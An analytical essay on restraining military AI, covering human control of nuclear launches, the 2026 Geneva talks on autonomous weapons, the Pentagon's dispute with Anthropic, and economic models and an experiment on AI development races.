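Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so an agreement to keep AI out of launch decisions would need few parties. The basic rule, that a person must decide whether to launch, is also simple. A famous incident shows why states might want it. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, distrusted the system and declared a false alarm. Fujimoto and Benz recount that satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missiles.

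When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made similar declarations and urged China and Russia to follow. But the Lima statement is a political commitment, not a treaty, and either government could drop it without breaking any law. It does not define human control or provide a way to check compliance, and Biden left office two months later. Six months after the meeting, Simmons-Edler and colleagues called the talks between the two countries a strong starting point but found that existing proposals lacked international commitment and technical detail.

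Most of the missing detail concerns AI that advises. A president who has a few minutes to decide, and sees only what an AI system has selected, is formally in control but may have little real choice. The American policy of 2022 required a human in the loop for any launch but did not mention AI that advises. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want a ban on AI that makes launch decisions, even under human supervision, and either a ban or tight limits on AI that advises. Limits on advice would be much harder to define. The Pentagon has planned to connect its nuclear command system to a wider network that uses AI to sort incoming information, according to Fujimoto and Benz.

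Lamberth and Scharre point out that an adversary could not see whether a state was keeping its promise. This matters less if leaders would insist on making the decision themselves anyway, but then the promise hardly restrains them. They may still be giving something up, because some strategists argue that automation would make a threat of retaliation more credible.

### Testing standards

Armies want weapons that work, so they already have reason to test AI. A shared standard would restrain them only if it required tests they would otherwise skip. Some of those tests are important. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn, for example, that a targeting model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, calls for a new review after a substantial update, but it does not define "substantial" or set a schedule for retesting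 models that continue to learn.

One proposal is for states to write common tests for military AI through a permanent, voluntary consortium. Its proponents prefer this to a treaty because a consortium could revise the tests as the technology changes. Each government would test its own systems with its own staff, so it would not have to reveal how they work. The consortium could start with a few members, and an army that tested its weapons properly would benefit even if its rivals did not test theirs.

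"Enough testing" is a matter of degree, however, so it is closer to "some gas" than "no gas". This may matter less than it did for bombing, because armies do much of their testing in peacetime, when complicated rules have worked better. Cheating is a greater worry, because if governments test their own systems, other states have to take their word for the results. Wan and colleagues compare such self-reporting to pupils marking their own homework. The consortium could coordinate audits, but auditors would have the same trouble checking software as any other inspectors.

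A standard also has to test for the right failures. On 28 February 2026 a Tomahawk missile destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, and Iranian authorities recorded 168 dead, more than 110 of them children. Wan and colleagues, citing a Military Times investigation, say the likely cause was old data in Maven, which still classified the site as a military compound. A test of how well the software recognises buildings would not have caught this error, but a rule about how often to update the data might have.

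## Whether governments are unable or unwilling

Diplomats began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014, and in November 2026 they gave themselves two more years. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon tried to shut out an American AI company that forbade two uses of its models. The Pentagon has much more power over a supplier at home than governments in Geneva have over their rivals. If governments fail to restrain military AI because they lack power, they should do better at home than in Geneva.

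### Twelve years of talks

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty against weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its protocols cover particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, as A News explains. Supporters of a ban on some autonomous weapons want to add another protocol.

The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one state can stop a proposal that all the others support. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the main states that have used this rule to block negotiations on a binding treaty. Human Rights Watch campaigns for such a treaty, but its list fits the news reports. The Japan Times' *Japan and U.S. block advancement in U.N. talks on autonomous weapons* (2021) reports that Japan, Australia and South Korea also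 opposed opening negotiations at the December 2021 review conference. The article gives a military reason for the opposition: autonomous weapons may react faster than people can and keep soldiers out of danger.

China, by contrast, said in 2021 that it did not oppose binding measures, provided that states first agreed on definitions, which looked difficult at the time. Part of the stalemate could then look like a problem of information, since nobody can ban a class of weapons without defining it.

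In 2023 the parties gave a group of government experts the narrower job of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). An instrument can be a treaty or a set of guidelines, so states that disagreed about whether the rules should be binding could still work on the same text.

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no single state can block it, but its resolutions do not bind states. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3 (Belarus, North Korea and Russia), with 15 abstentions. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that a further resolution won 163 votes on 29 October 2026 in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. The ICRC reads this resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument.

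### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings spread over three years. Their chairman, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented it to a preparatory meeting the following week. According to the automatic transcript in United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the agreed elements include:

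- a description of what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon
- a statement that humanitarian law applies to these weapons, with related prohibitions and regulations
- a requirement of control and human judgement, so that the weapons' use complies with the law
- measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, based on the requirement that its use and expected effects can be understood
- measures on responsibility and accountability.

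GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The American delegate told the preparatory meeting that the group had long failed to agree on a description, partly because the technology was changing quickly. By September 2026 the states had agreed on one, so the lack of a definition could no longer explain much of the stalemate.

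The rest of the text was weaker than many states had wanted. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. France said the text omitted several subjects, including legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission settings, and the technical side of testing. Panama said it lacked practical guidance on how people should exercise control. Türkiye joined the consensus only on the understanding that the elements created no new legal obligations, according to United Nations transcripts.

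Even so, Russia and the United States had both accepted a text that requires human control, which is more than a pessimist might have predicted. Accepting it placed few limits on them as long as it stayed non-binding. At the same meeting, Russia said that each state should decide for itself how to exercise that control.

### The review conference of November 2026

The parties then had to decide whether to turn the elements into a protocol. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations to produce a draft protocol within a year. On 23 October, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on new weapons, proposed a slower timetable. The United States wanted non-binding guidelines and planned to take five years to write them, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, which cites the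 American broadcaster NPR.

The conference opened on 16 November and stalled at once. Russia blocked the agenda by demanding that observers, such as campaign groups, speak only at the end of each session. No other state supported the demand. Farge (2026) reports in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* that further Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, and that the talks ended after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules on a short timetable. The United States, Russia and Israel were among those that opposed them.

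Delegates spent much of the last night on a few words. Julien Thöni, the conference's Swiss president, told reporters that some delegations refused to accept "negotiate", so the parties settled on a milder verb. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* gives that verb as "develop", while the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives it as "elaborate".

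| | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal of the seven countries | 25 days of negotiation | A draft protocol in 2027 |
| Schialer's proposal | 15 days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028 | A draft protocol by 2028 |
| American plan | Drafting over five years | Non-binding guidelines |
| Agreed on 21 November | The experts develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028 | An instrument of undecided legal force |

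Under the agreed mandate, the instrument will address how states apply and implement humanitarian law to autonomous weapons, as well as "other possible measures". In 2028 the experts are to recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol, according to A News. Nobody has promised to accept the recommendation. Thöni said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under humanitarian law and which they can only regulate.

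Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. But she admitted that António Guterres, the secretary-general, had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. A News reports that the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate and called it a missed opportunity. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate" and of closed meetings that excluded campaigners.

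A diplomat quoted in Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) was more balanced, saying that the military powers had put many obstacles in the way of a protocol, but that one was still possible and the mandate was short. This seems fair. The parties had never before agreed to develop an instrument on these weapons by a set date, and the 2021 conference had produced nothing comparable. But the United States and Russia gave up nothing they wanted to keep, and either can still block a protocol in 2028.

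### Why the opponents refused

Russia argued in September that humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and said it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. It added that autonomous weapons have great advantages and can reduce the harm war does. In June, President Trump had made a similar argument about precise strikes.

The American delegate was less blunt, praising the experts' text and saying that the group needed more time to work out how existing law applies and when a state should review a modified weapon. The United States also suggested a mandate of several years, specialist subgroups, and voluntary exchanges in which states would describe their own practice. India also wanted enough time for further deliberation. It warned against stigmatising new technologies or impeding legitimate research, and asked others to recognise that states face different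 security conditions.

These arguments have some merit. Rules written too early may ban a weapon that would have spared civilians, or fail to cover the one that ends up doing the damage. France, which did not oppose negotiations, also thought the text had technical gaps. But a need for more detail is a reason to negotiate carefully, and it does not explain why the result should be non-binding, which Washington wanted before anyone had worked out the detail.

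### Power, information and will in Geneva

The 100 or so states that wanted binding rules were unable to impose them on the others, because a state is bound only by treaties it accepts. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) accuses some states of "weaponizing" the consensus rule, and a majority vote would have produced a stronger mandate. But it could not have made Russia or the United States sign the resulting treaty.

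The willing states could also leave the current talks and negotiate through the General Assembly, or on their own, as others did over cluster munitions. They have hesitated partly because they want the military powers to take part. South Africa, for example, argued for a negotiating mandate but cautioned against moving the talks elsewhere. These states are unable to restrain the military powers, but they could restrict their own armies now.

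The United States and Russia both had the power to accept a mandate to negotiate. A lack of information may better explain their refusal, because software is hard to inspect and a state might reasonably reject a ban that its rivals could break in secret. Neither delegation gave this reason in September, but that is weak evidence against it, since diplomats do not always state their real reasons.

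The consensus rule offers a better test, because it lets any state veto an agreement. If the United States would have welcomed a ban it could verify, and feared only an unverifiable one, it could have agreed to negotiate and then vetoed the result if the checks were too weak. It would have risked little, and might have learned whether adequate checks are possible. Washington and Moscow refused even to open negotiations, which suggests that they did not much want the ban.

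The evidence from Geneva points mostly to governments being unwilling, rather than unable, to restrain the weapon. Some of their conduct can be explained by how negotiations work. Talks create expectations, and a nearly finished text might have ended up in another forum where no state had a veto, so a state that disliked the likely text had reason to stop the process early. Even then, it was protecting its freedom to use the weapon.

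The size of the majorities is weak evidence of restraint. Most of the 163 states in the October vote do not build advanced autonomous weapons, so they gave up nothing by voting in favour.

### What American policy already requires

The United States limits its own autonomous weapons. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Systems must go through realistic testing, and senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the forces receive them.

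The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, though people often say it does. "Appropriate" can mean that an officer decides where and when to switch on a weapon that then picks its own targets. Some systems need no senior review, including certain weapons that defend ships and bases under human supervision, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for others when the military need is urgent.

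These rules are evidence of some will for restraint, because they take time and money to follow and the Pentagon adopted them without a treaty. But the Pentagon can rewrite them. The US military can lawfully field a weapon that selects and attacks people on its own, provided that the weapon passes the reviews and its use complies with the laws of war. The dispute with Anthropic was about uses that the law permits but the company would not allow.

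### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic makes the Claude models, which the Pentagon was already using on classified networks. Anthropic was willing to support most military work but refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy required contracts to permit "any lawful use", and the two sides could not agree.

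Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the limits in a public statement in February. He accepted that autonomous weapons might one day prove necessary for national defence, but he said that current models are too unreliable to run them and that the company had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving the models. He also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. The government can lawfully buy records of people's movements and browsing, and an AI system can combine millions of individually harmless pieces of data into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

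Pentagon officials replied that they had no interest in either use, and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal anyway. But they would not accept a private company deciding which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out. There is a good democratic argument for this position, since voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon but not a software supplier. Commanders also need to know before an operation begins that their tools will work throughout, and planning would become very difficult if every supplier had its own list of forbidden uses.

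Anthropic could argue that its limits would have made little practical difference to the Pentagon if the Pentagon did not intend to do either of the things they prohibited. The Pentagon could reply that, in that case, Anthropic could have relied on the law and on Directive 3000.09. Anthropic did not because, as the directive shows, a use can meet every American legal requirement and still be one the company prohibits.

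The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. The label is meant for suppliers through which an enemy might spy on or sabotage American systems. It goes much further than ending a contract, because it can stop other defence contractors from using the company's products in their work for the Pentagon.

Anthropic sued in two courts. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures challenged in her court. She thought the government was probably punishing the company for airing the disagreement in public, which would violate its constitutional right to free speech. She also noted that a department worried about Claude could stop using it. In April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under a different law. It gave less weight to the company's financial losses than to the danger of judges managing how the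 military obtains vital technology during a war.

Both of those orders were provisional. Another ruling followed in California on 27 August, and an appeals court ruled 2 to 1 on 25 September. The litigation concerns how far the government may go in punishing a supplier. No one disputed the government's narrower power to choose whom it buys from, which Amodei had acknowledged.

### What the power to exclude a supplier shows

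A government that can turn away a supplier for having limits can also require suppliers to have them. The Pentagon could write Anthropic's two prohibitions into every contract, or demand proof that a model is reliable enough for a given task, and companies that wanted the business would have to comply. Instead, the Pentagon used its buying power to remove limits, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that governments are too weak to influence AI developers.

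The episode fits Hinton's picture of a strong defence department better than Suleyman's picture of a weak state. It does not refute Suleyman, because he also worries about small groups with cheap tools. Such groups do not seek Pentagon contracts, so they are out of the department's reach, as are foreign developers.

This power had limits even at home. When threatened with exclusion, Anthropic accepted the loss of business rather than drop its two prohibitions. Officials had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry. Governments can set conditions for a company more easily than they can force it to do work it objects to, and requiring safety tests would be setting a condition.

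The Pentagon did not obviously lack information either. Anthropic, which made the model, was telling the Pentagon that the model was not ready for one of the disputed uses. The Pentagon might reasonably have thought Anthropic too cautious, but it could have tested the claim, and its own directive already called for testing.

The remaining question is whether governments are willing to restrain military AI. The Pentagon's refusal to let Anthropic restrain it is weaker evidence of unwillingness than it may look, because the Pentagon did not say it would reject the same limits if Congress imposed them. An official could consistently favour a law against fully autonomous weapons while denying that Anthropic should decide the matter. But the administration has shown no sign of wanting such a law, and the objection to private control cannot explain why it opposed binding rules in Geneva, where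 states would have written them.

### Whether rivalry makes the difference meaningless

Someone who agrees with Hinton could accept all of this and say that it changes nothing. The United States opposes limits because it fears China and Russia, they oppose limits because they fear the United States, and no government can remove its rivals. A man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint could have refused, but we would still explain his choice by the threat. If rivalry always leads governments to the same decision, there may be no real difference between being unwilling and being unable.

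This reply is strong as a prediction about the next few years, because the great powers are unlikely to ban autonomous weapons by 2028, whatever the reason. But the remedy depends on whether governments are unable or unwilling to act. Giving a government more power would not help if it doesn't want to act. If it is unwilling because it fears a rival, a common rule with good checks might help.

The first table of scores for developers A and B shows what a frightened state should do when somebody offers it such a rule. If both sides race, each gets 2. If both keep the rule, each gets 3, and a state that keeps it while the other cheats gets 1. Let *q* be the chance that the other side would cheat without being caught. Signing and keeping the rule is then worth

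3 × (1 − *q*) + 1 × *q* = 3 − 2*q*,

which is more than 2 as long as *q* is below one half. With a 30 per cent chance of cheating, the rule is worth 2.4 and the race is worth 2. A state with these scores might well refuse to hold back alone, but it would want a common rule unless it expected the other side to cheat more often than not. (The calculation assumes that the state would keep its own word. The same scores would tempt it to cheat as well, which is why the checks have to cover everyone.)

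So rivalry alone does not explain why a state refuses to negotiate a common rule. The state must also distrust the checks on compliance, or think it would do better in the race than under the rule. A government that believes it is ahead, as Hegseth does, may well prefer to race. That preference could change if the lead disappeared or if accidents made the race look worse.

Ukraine's position weakens the claim that rivalry determines whether governments accept limits. Ukraine has as good an excuse as any country for refusing limits on drones. Yet LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site citing the Guardian, lists it among the states that supported a protocol or were prepared to accept one. Its position may have been partly tactical, since it could expect Russia to block the protocol. But it is also what the calculation would predict for a country that fears its enemy's weapons and would gain from a rule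 that bound them both. The United States, which faced no comparable danger, opposed binding rules.

Military rivalry also doesn't fully explain why the Pentagon rejected both limits. An army that gives up autonomous weapons may lose a battle to one that keeps them, but it is much harder to see how an American promise not to conduct mass surveillance of Americans would help China win a war.

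## When competition lowers safety in models and in an experiment

Rivalry does not fully explain why governments reject limits, and it may not fully explain why AI companies rush. In the Oxford model of 2013, each team chose its safety level once, so none could respond to the others. Real companies can watch each other and change course. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when this is enough for profit-seeking firms to slow down so that safety work can keep up.

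### Two firms and a moving safety line

In their model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a race), and can change it at any moment. Safety research pushes a threshold forward at a constant speed *g*, which is less than 1. No disaster can happen while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and it would end both firms' profits for good. The firms cannot speed up the safety research, so they can reduce the risk only by going slowly.

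At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of *a*, while its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of *b*. Since *a* is larger than *b*, both firms earn more when they advance together.

Suppose the firms start level, exactly at the threshold. If both race, their profits grow at *a* − *b*, but they face a disaster risk of *h* a year. If both pace themselves to the threshold, their profits grow at only *g*(*a* − *b*), without the risk. A profit of 1 a year that grows at rate *x* is worth 1/(*r* − *x*) today, where *r* is the discount rate, and a risk of losing everything works like a higher discount rate. For each firm, then,

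racing together is worth 1 / (*r* − (*a* − *b*) + *h*), and

pacing together is worth 1 / (*r* − *g*(*a* − *b*)).

Pacing gives at least as high a payoff when *h* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*). The right-hand side is the growth each firm gives up when both slow down.

A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − *g*)*a*, because its rival's progress keeps reducing its profit. If the risk exceeds even this amount, a firm in the lead will slow down while its rival is still racing to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh show that these two amounts separate three kinds of outcome.

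In an invented example, a firm's own progress adds 60 per cent a year to its profit, its rival's progress takes away 40 per cent, and the discount rate is 30 per cent. The threshold moves at half of full speed. If both firms slow down, each loses 10 percentage points of growth a year, while a firm that slows down alone loses 30. The values in the table are in years of current profit.

| Yearly risk while racing | Both race | Both pace | What the firms can settle on |
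|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.7 | 5 | Only racing |
| 20% | 3.3 | 5 | Racing or pacing |
| 40% | 2 | 5 | Only pacing |

(The table keeps the risk constant above the threshold. In the paper it can rise with distance, and the same cutoffs then apply to the constant risk that would make racing equally valuable.)

When the risk is 5 per cent, the firms would race even if they decided together, so competition doesn't make them less careful than they want to be. The public might still want more care, because the firms count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also counted some of society's losses would pace themselves more readily.

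A risk of 20 per cent produces a trust dilemma, but the firms can deter each other from speeding up if both pace themselves and threaten to race from then on if either ever breaks pace. The model cannot predict whether real firms would both pace themselves or both race.

Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If the threshold moved at 80 per cent of full speed instead of 50, firms that slowed down together would each lose only 4 points of growth, and a risk of 5 per cent would be enough to make pacing possible. A government might therefore help companies restrain themselves by paying for safety research, even without regulating them.

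Delay makes restraint harder. If the firms are already far above the threshold, they would have to pause for a long time before safety research caught up, and they would be in danger throughout the pause. If they are far enough above it, they prefer to keep racing, even when they would have paced themselves had they started at the threshold.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

The threat to race works only if firms notice cheating. AI companies often use models internally before releasing them, so a company can be further ahead than it looks. Fudenberg and Koh represent this by adding a fixed delay between when a firm develops a capability and when its rival sees it.

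During that delay, a firm can race while its rival still thinks both are pacing themselves. Once the rival finds out, it races too, but it can't close the gap because both firms now move at the same top speed. The firm that cheated keeps its lead until a disaster happens. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead and the more tempting it is to cheat.

With the invented numbers above and a risk of 20 per cent, the formula implies that firms can keep pacing themselves if they discover secret progress within about 2.9 years. At a risk of 12 per cent, they have to discover it within about six months. If discovery takes longer, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, and competition makes them less careful than both would like to be. The delay makes no difference at a risk of 5 per cent, because the firms want to race anyway, or at 40 per cent, because they can pace themselves however long it is.

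Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator, such as the non-profit METR, track their internal progress. Armstrong and colleagues found, by contrast, that a race is safest when no team knows any team's capability. But their teams race only once, so they can't use what they know to deter a rival the way firms in a continuing race can.

Models of a single race also differ on the effects of information. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, states that learn about each other's capabilities compete less if they find a large gap, but have no such reason to hold back if the gap is small. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more likely to decide the winner.

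### The prize and the shared danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a November 2026 paper by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses real units of time and computing power, which *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* does not. Its model covers a "takeoff" period, which starts when AI can automate the engineering behind machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

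Three companies each decide how much of their computing power to put into making AI more capable. Safety research always gets 5 per cent, and customers get the rest. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a slower company knows more about safety when it reaches each dangerous stage. A catastrophe at any company ruins all three. If there is no catastrophe, one company wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value. A one-year lead multiplies a company's odds of winning against a rival by 2.5.

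Two forces push the companies to speed up. The first is the loss from waiting. If one company delays by a month, its expected payoff falls by 0.25 per cent because the money comes later, and by another 2.5 per cent because it is less likely to win the prize. The second is an externality. A company that waits alone removes only a third of the danger that all three would remove by waiting together, and its rivals share that benefit without waiting themselves.

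A company will therefore wait a month only if a month's wait by everyone would reduce the danger by at least 3 × 2.75, or about 8.3 per cent. Danger means the rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. A common rule would delay every company equally and leave their chances of winning the prize unchanged, so each would lose only 0.25 per cent by waiting a month. The companies would jointly accept a month's delay for a thirty-third of the safety gain that each requires when it decides alone.

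| | Safety gain required for a month's delay | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race without the externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Race without the prize for speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | – | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

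(The 37 months come from applying the paper's formula to a research share of 3.1 per cent.)

The two forces strengthen each other, so the share of the extra danger that comes from the prize for speed depends on which force is removed first. Removing the prize first closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the externality is removed first, removing the prize closes only 39 per cent. The average of the two is 65 per cent.

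The common rule in this model is close to a ban on capability research. Takeoff still ends after 69 months because the model assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever the companies do. By then they have almost 3,000 times as much as at the start, so even 0.06 per cent of it is more than they began with. It is hard to see who would pay for so much hardware if the companies' products barely improved for years. The policy in the last row of the table is easier to imagine, but it leaves a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

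### What one company can achieve alone

If one of the three companies cuts its research to 0.06 per cent without waiting for a rule, its rivals slow down from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That drop is 27 per cent of the drop under the common rule.

Most of the improvement comes from the company's own caution. The company created a third of the danger, and removing nearly all of that third would lower the chance of catastrophe to about 61 per cent even if its rivals did not react. The other two thirds come from those rivals, which still want to win. By slowing down, the company has given up most of its own chance of winning.

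In Gan's model, a voluntary promise by all three companies to slow down would not hold either, since each would gain by breaking it. Fudenberg and Koh reach a different result because companies in their model can respond as soon as they see a rival break its promise. Gan's companies choose one research share for the whole period, so they can't punish the rival. Whether AI companies need a government to slow them down may therefore depend on how quickly they could detect and respond to cheating.

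Requiring more safety research helps much less without a common rule on speed. If every company has to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety, racing companies use the rest for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 53.6 per cent. With a common rule on speed as well, it falls to 4.1 per cent. For this reason Gan expects the White House Accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls and audits but not speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

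If the companies published every finding immediately, they would slow down as much as they would under a common rule, because nobody could get ahead and each company's research would make everyone's AI more dangerous, including its own. Gan treats this full openness as an ideal case. Real companies publish late or keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

### Where the numbers come from

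Gan writes that the inputs describe a scenario and are not estimates of any company's capabilities or of the risk of catastrophe, so these figures are not forecasts. The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the number of companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development.

Gan also assumes that racing companies put half of their computing power into research, and sets the strength of the contest for the prize at the level that would make them choose that share. The model therefore shows how strongly the market would have to reward speed for companies to race, but it can't show that they will. The large role of the prize is partly a result of this method.

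The method has limits. No strength of contest makes the companies choose 50 per cent in any of the following cases:

- Takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months.
- The chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent.
- A 12-month pause would leave that chance above about 49 per cent, compared with 40 per cent in the main version.
- More than about 79 per cent of the danger comes from having powerful AI in use, and the rest from advancing quickly. The main version splits the danger equally.

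The companies do not become careful in these cases. With a short takeoff and the original contest, they put 95 per cent of their computing power into research, the most the model allows. When the chance of catastrophe is very low, impatience and the externality push them past 50 per cent even without a prize. This matters because surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of that chance of 5 to 10 per cent, according to Gan. But the researchers were not asked about an 18-month takeoff at full speed, and their estimates for that would presumably be higher.

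Gan also runs the model with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed. A common rule then reduces the chance to 3.8 per cent, a much smaller absolute improvement than before. The prize accounts on average for 44 per cent of the gap, instead of 65 per cent.

The most important assumption may be that waiting makes AI safer. If safety researchers learned nothing in the extra months, a slower takeoff would only mean more time living with dangerous systems. Racing companies would then not slow down, and a common rule would not make them. People who doubt that current safety research is making much progress have reason to doubt the benefits of pacing too, unless slower development would itself improve the research.

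### How many companies

In the main version of Gan's model, two companies put 11 per cent of their computing power into research and face a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe. With four companies, the share put into research rises to 95 per cent and the chance of catastrophe to 81 per cent. Each new company brings its own computing power, so the industry's total also grows.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead divide a fixed amount of resources among the firms. Each firm splits its share between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which makes AGI less likely to be disastrous. In this model, dividing the industry into more firms moves resources from safety to speed, which raises the risk that AGI is disastrous when it arrives. More competitors therefore mean more danger in two quite different models, as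 well as in the Oxford model.

They also identify a critical market size, above which firms race even though they expect building AGI to leave them worse off. Suppose, for example, that a firm values building AGI at −1 and a rival building it at −2. The firm would prefer that nobody build it, but if it expects a rival to succeed, it will try to build it first. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

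Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider several remedies, including mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public developer. Each helps only in some circumstances. Vipra and Korinek's objections to mergers apply here too.

### When unsafe play spreads

The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University, and his colleagues built a simpler model in which developers copy whichever strategy is doing better. Two developers race for a large prize. A developer that ignores safety moves *s* times as fast as a safe one, but there is a probability *p* that its shortcuts cause a disaster in which it loses everything. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) sets out the model's main results.

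If both are unsafe, they share the prize *s* times as soon but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. They would do better being safe together if *s*(1 − *p*) < 1, or equivalently if *p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

But a developer does not know which kind of rival it will meet. Suppose both kinds are equally common. A safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one. The unsafe developer therefore gets three times as much on average, *s* times as fast, with probability 1 − *p*. The safe developer does better only if 3*s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

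If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two limits are 33 and 78 per cent. Below 33 per cent, developers are better off being unsafe. Above 78 per cent, safety spreads by itself. Between the two limits, unsafe behaviour spreads although everyone would prefer safety. In the model, this is the only range where there is a reason for safety rules in a short race.

When the race is long and the risk is low, developers may be more cautious than would be best for them as a group. Cimpeanu and colleagues also find less unsafe behaviour when a few developers compete with many others while most compete with only a few, as in many real industries.

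### Pairs of players in an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* then describes how Elias Fernández Domingos and Han tested a similar race with people. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose safe development, which moved them 1 step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and immediately paid them more. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

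Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 tokens, worth £2, but could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. A player who had always chosen the unsafe option had a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of a setback, depending on the group, and one who had chosen it half the time had half that chance. If the players tied, they shared the prize and each risked a setback.

The table shows the average number of tokens for players who make the same choice in every round, assuming the game lasts its expected nine rounds.

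| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At 10 per cent, the unsafe option is better whatever the rival does. At 60 per cent the players are in a trust dilemma, since safety is best against a safe rival but a bad choice against an unsafe one. At 90 per cent, a player gains almost nothing by matching an unsafe rival. (Players who switch during the game have other possibilities.)

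Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected players to choose more safely at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60, and they expected players' general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose the unsafe option 56 per cent of the time at both levels, although, judging by the table, it was a much worse choice at 90 per cent. The researchers added the 10 per cent group after seeing how people behaved, and its members chose the unsafe option 64 per cent of the time.

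Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 participants. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so. In the fullest version of their analysis the coefficient is 0.607. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to that power gives an odds ratio of 1.83, so the odds of an unsafe choice were 83 per cent higher after an unsafe move by the opponent. A player who would otherwise have had an even chance of choosing the unsafe option would have a chance of about 65 per cent. (This applies to a player who was safe in the previous round and whose position in the race was average.)

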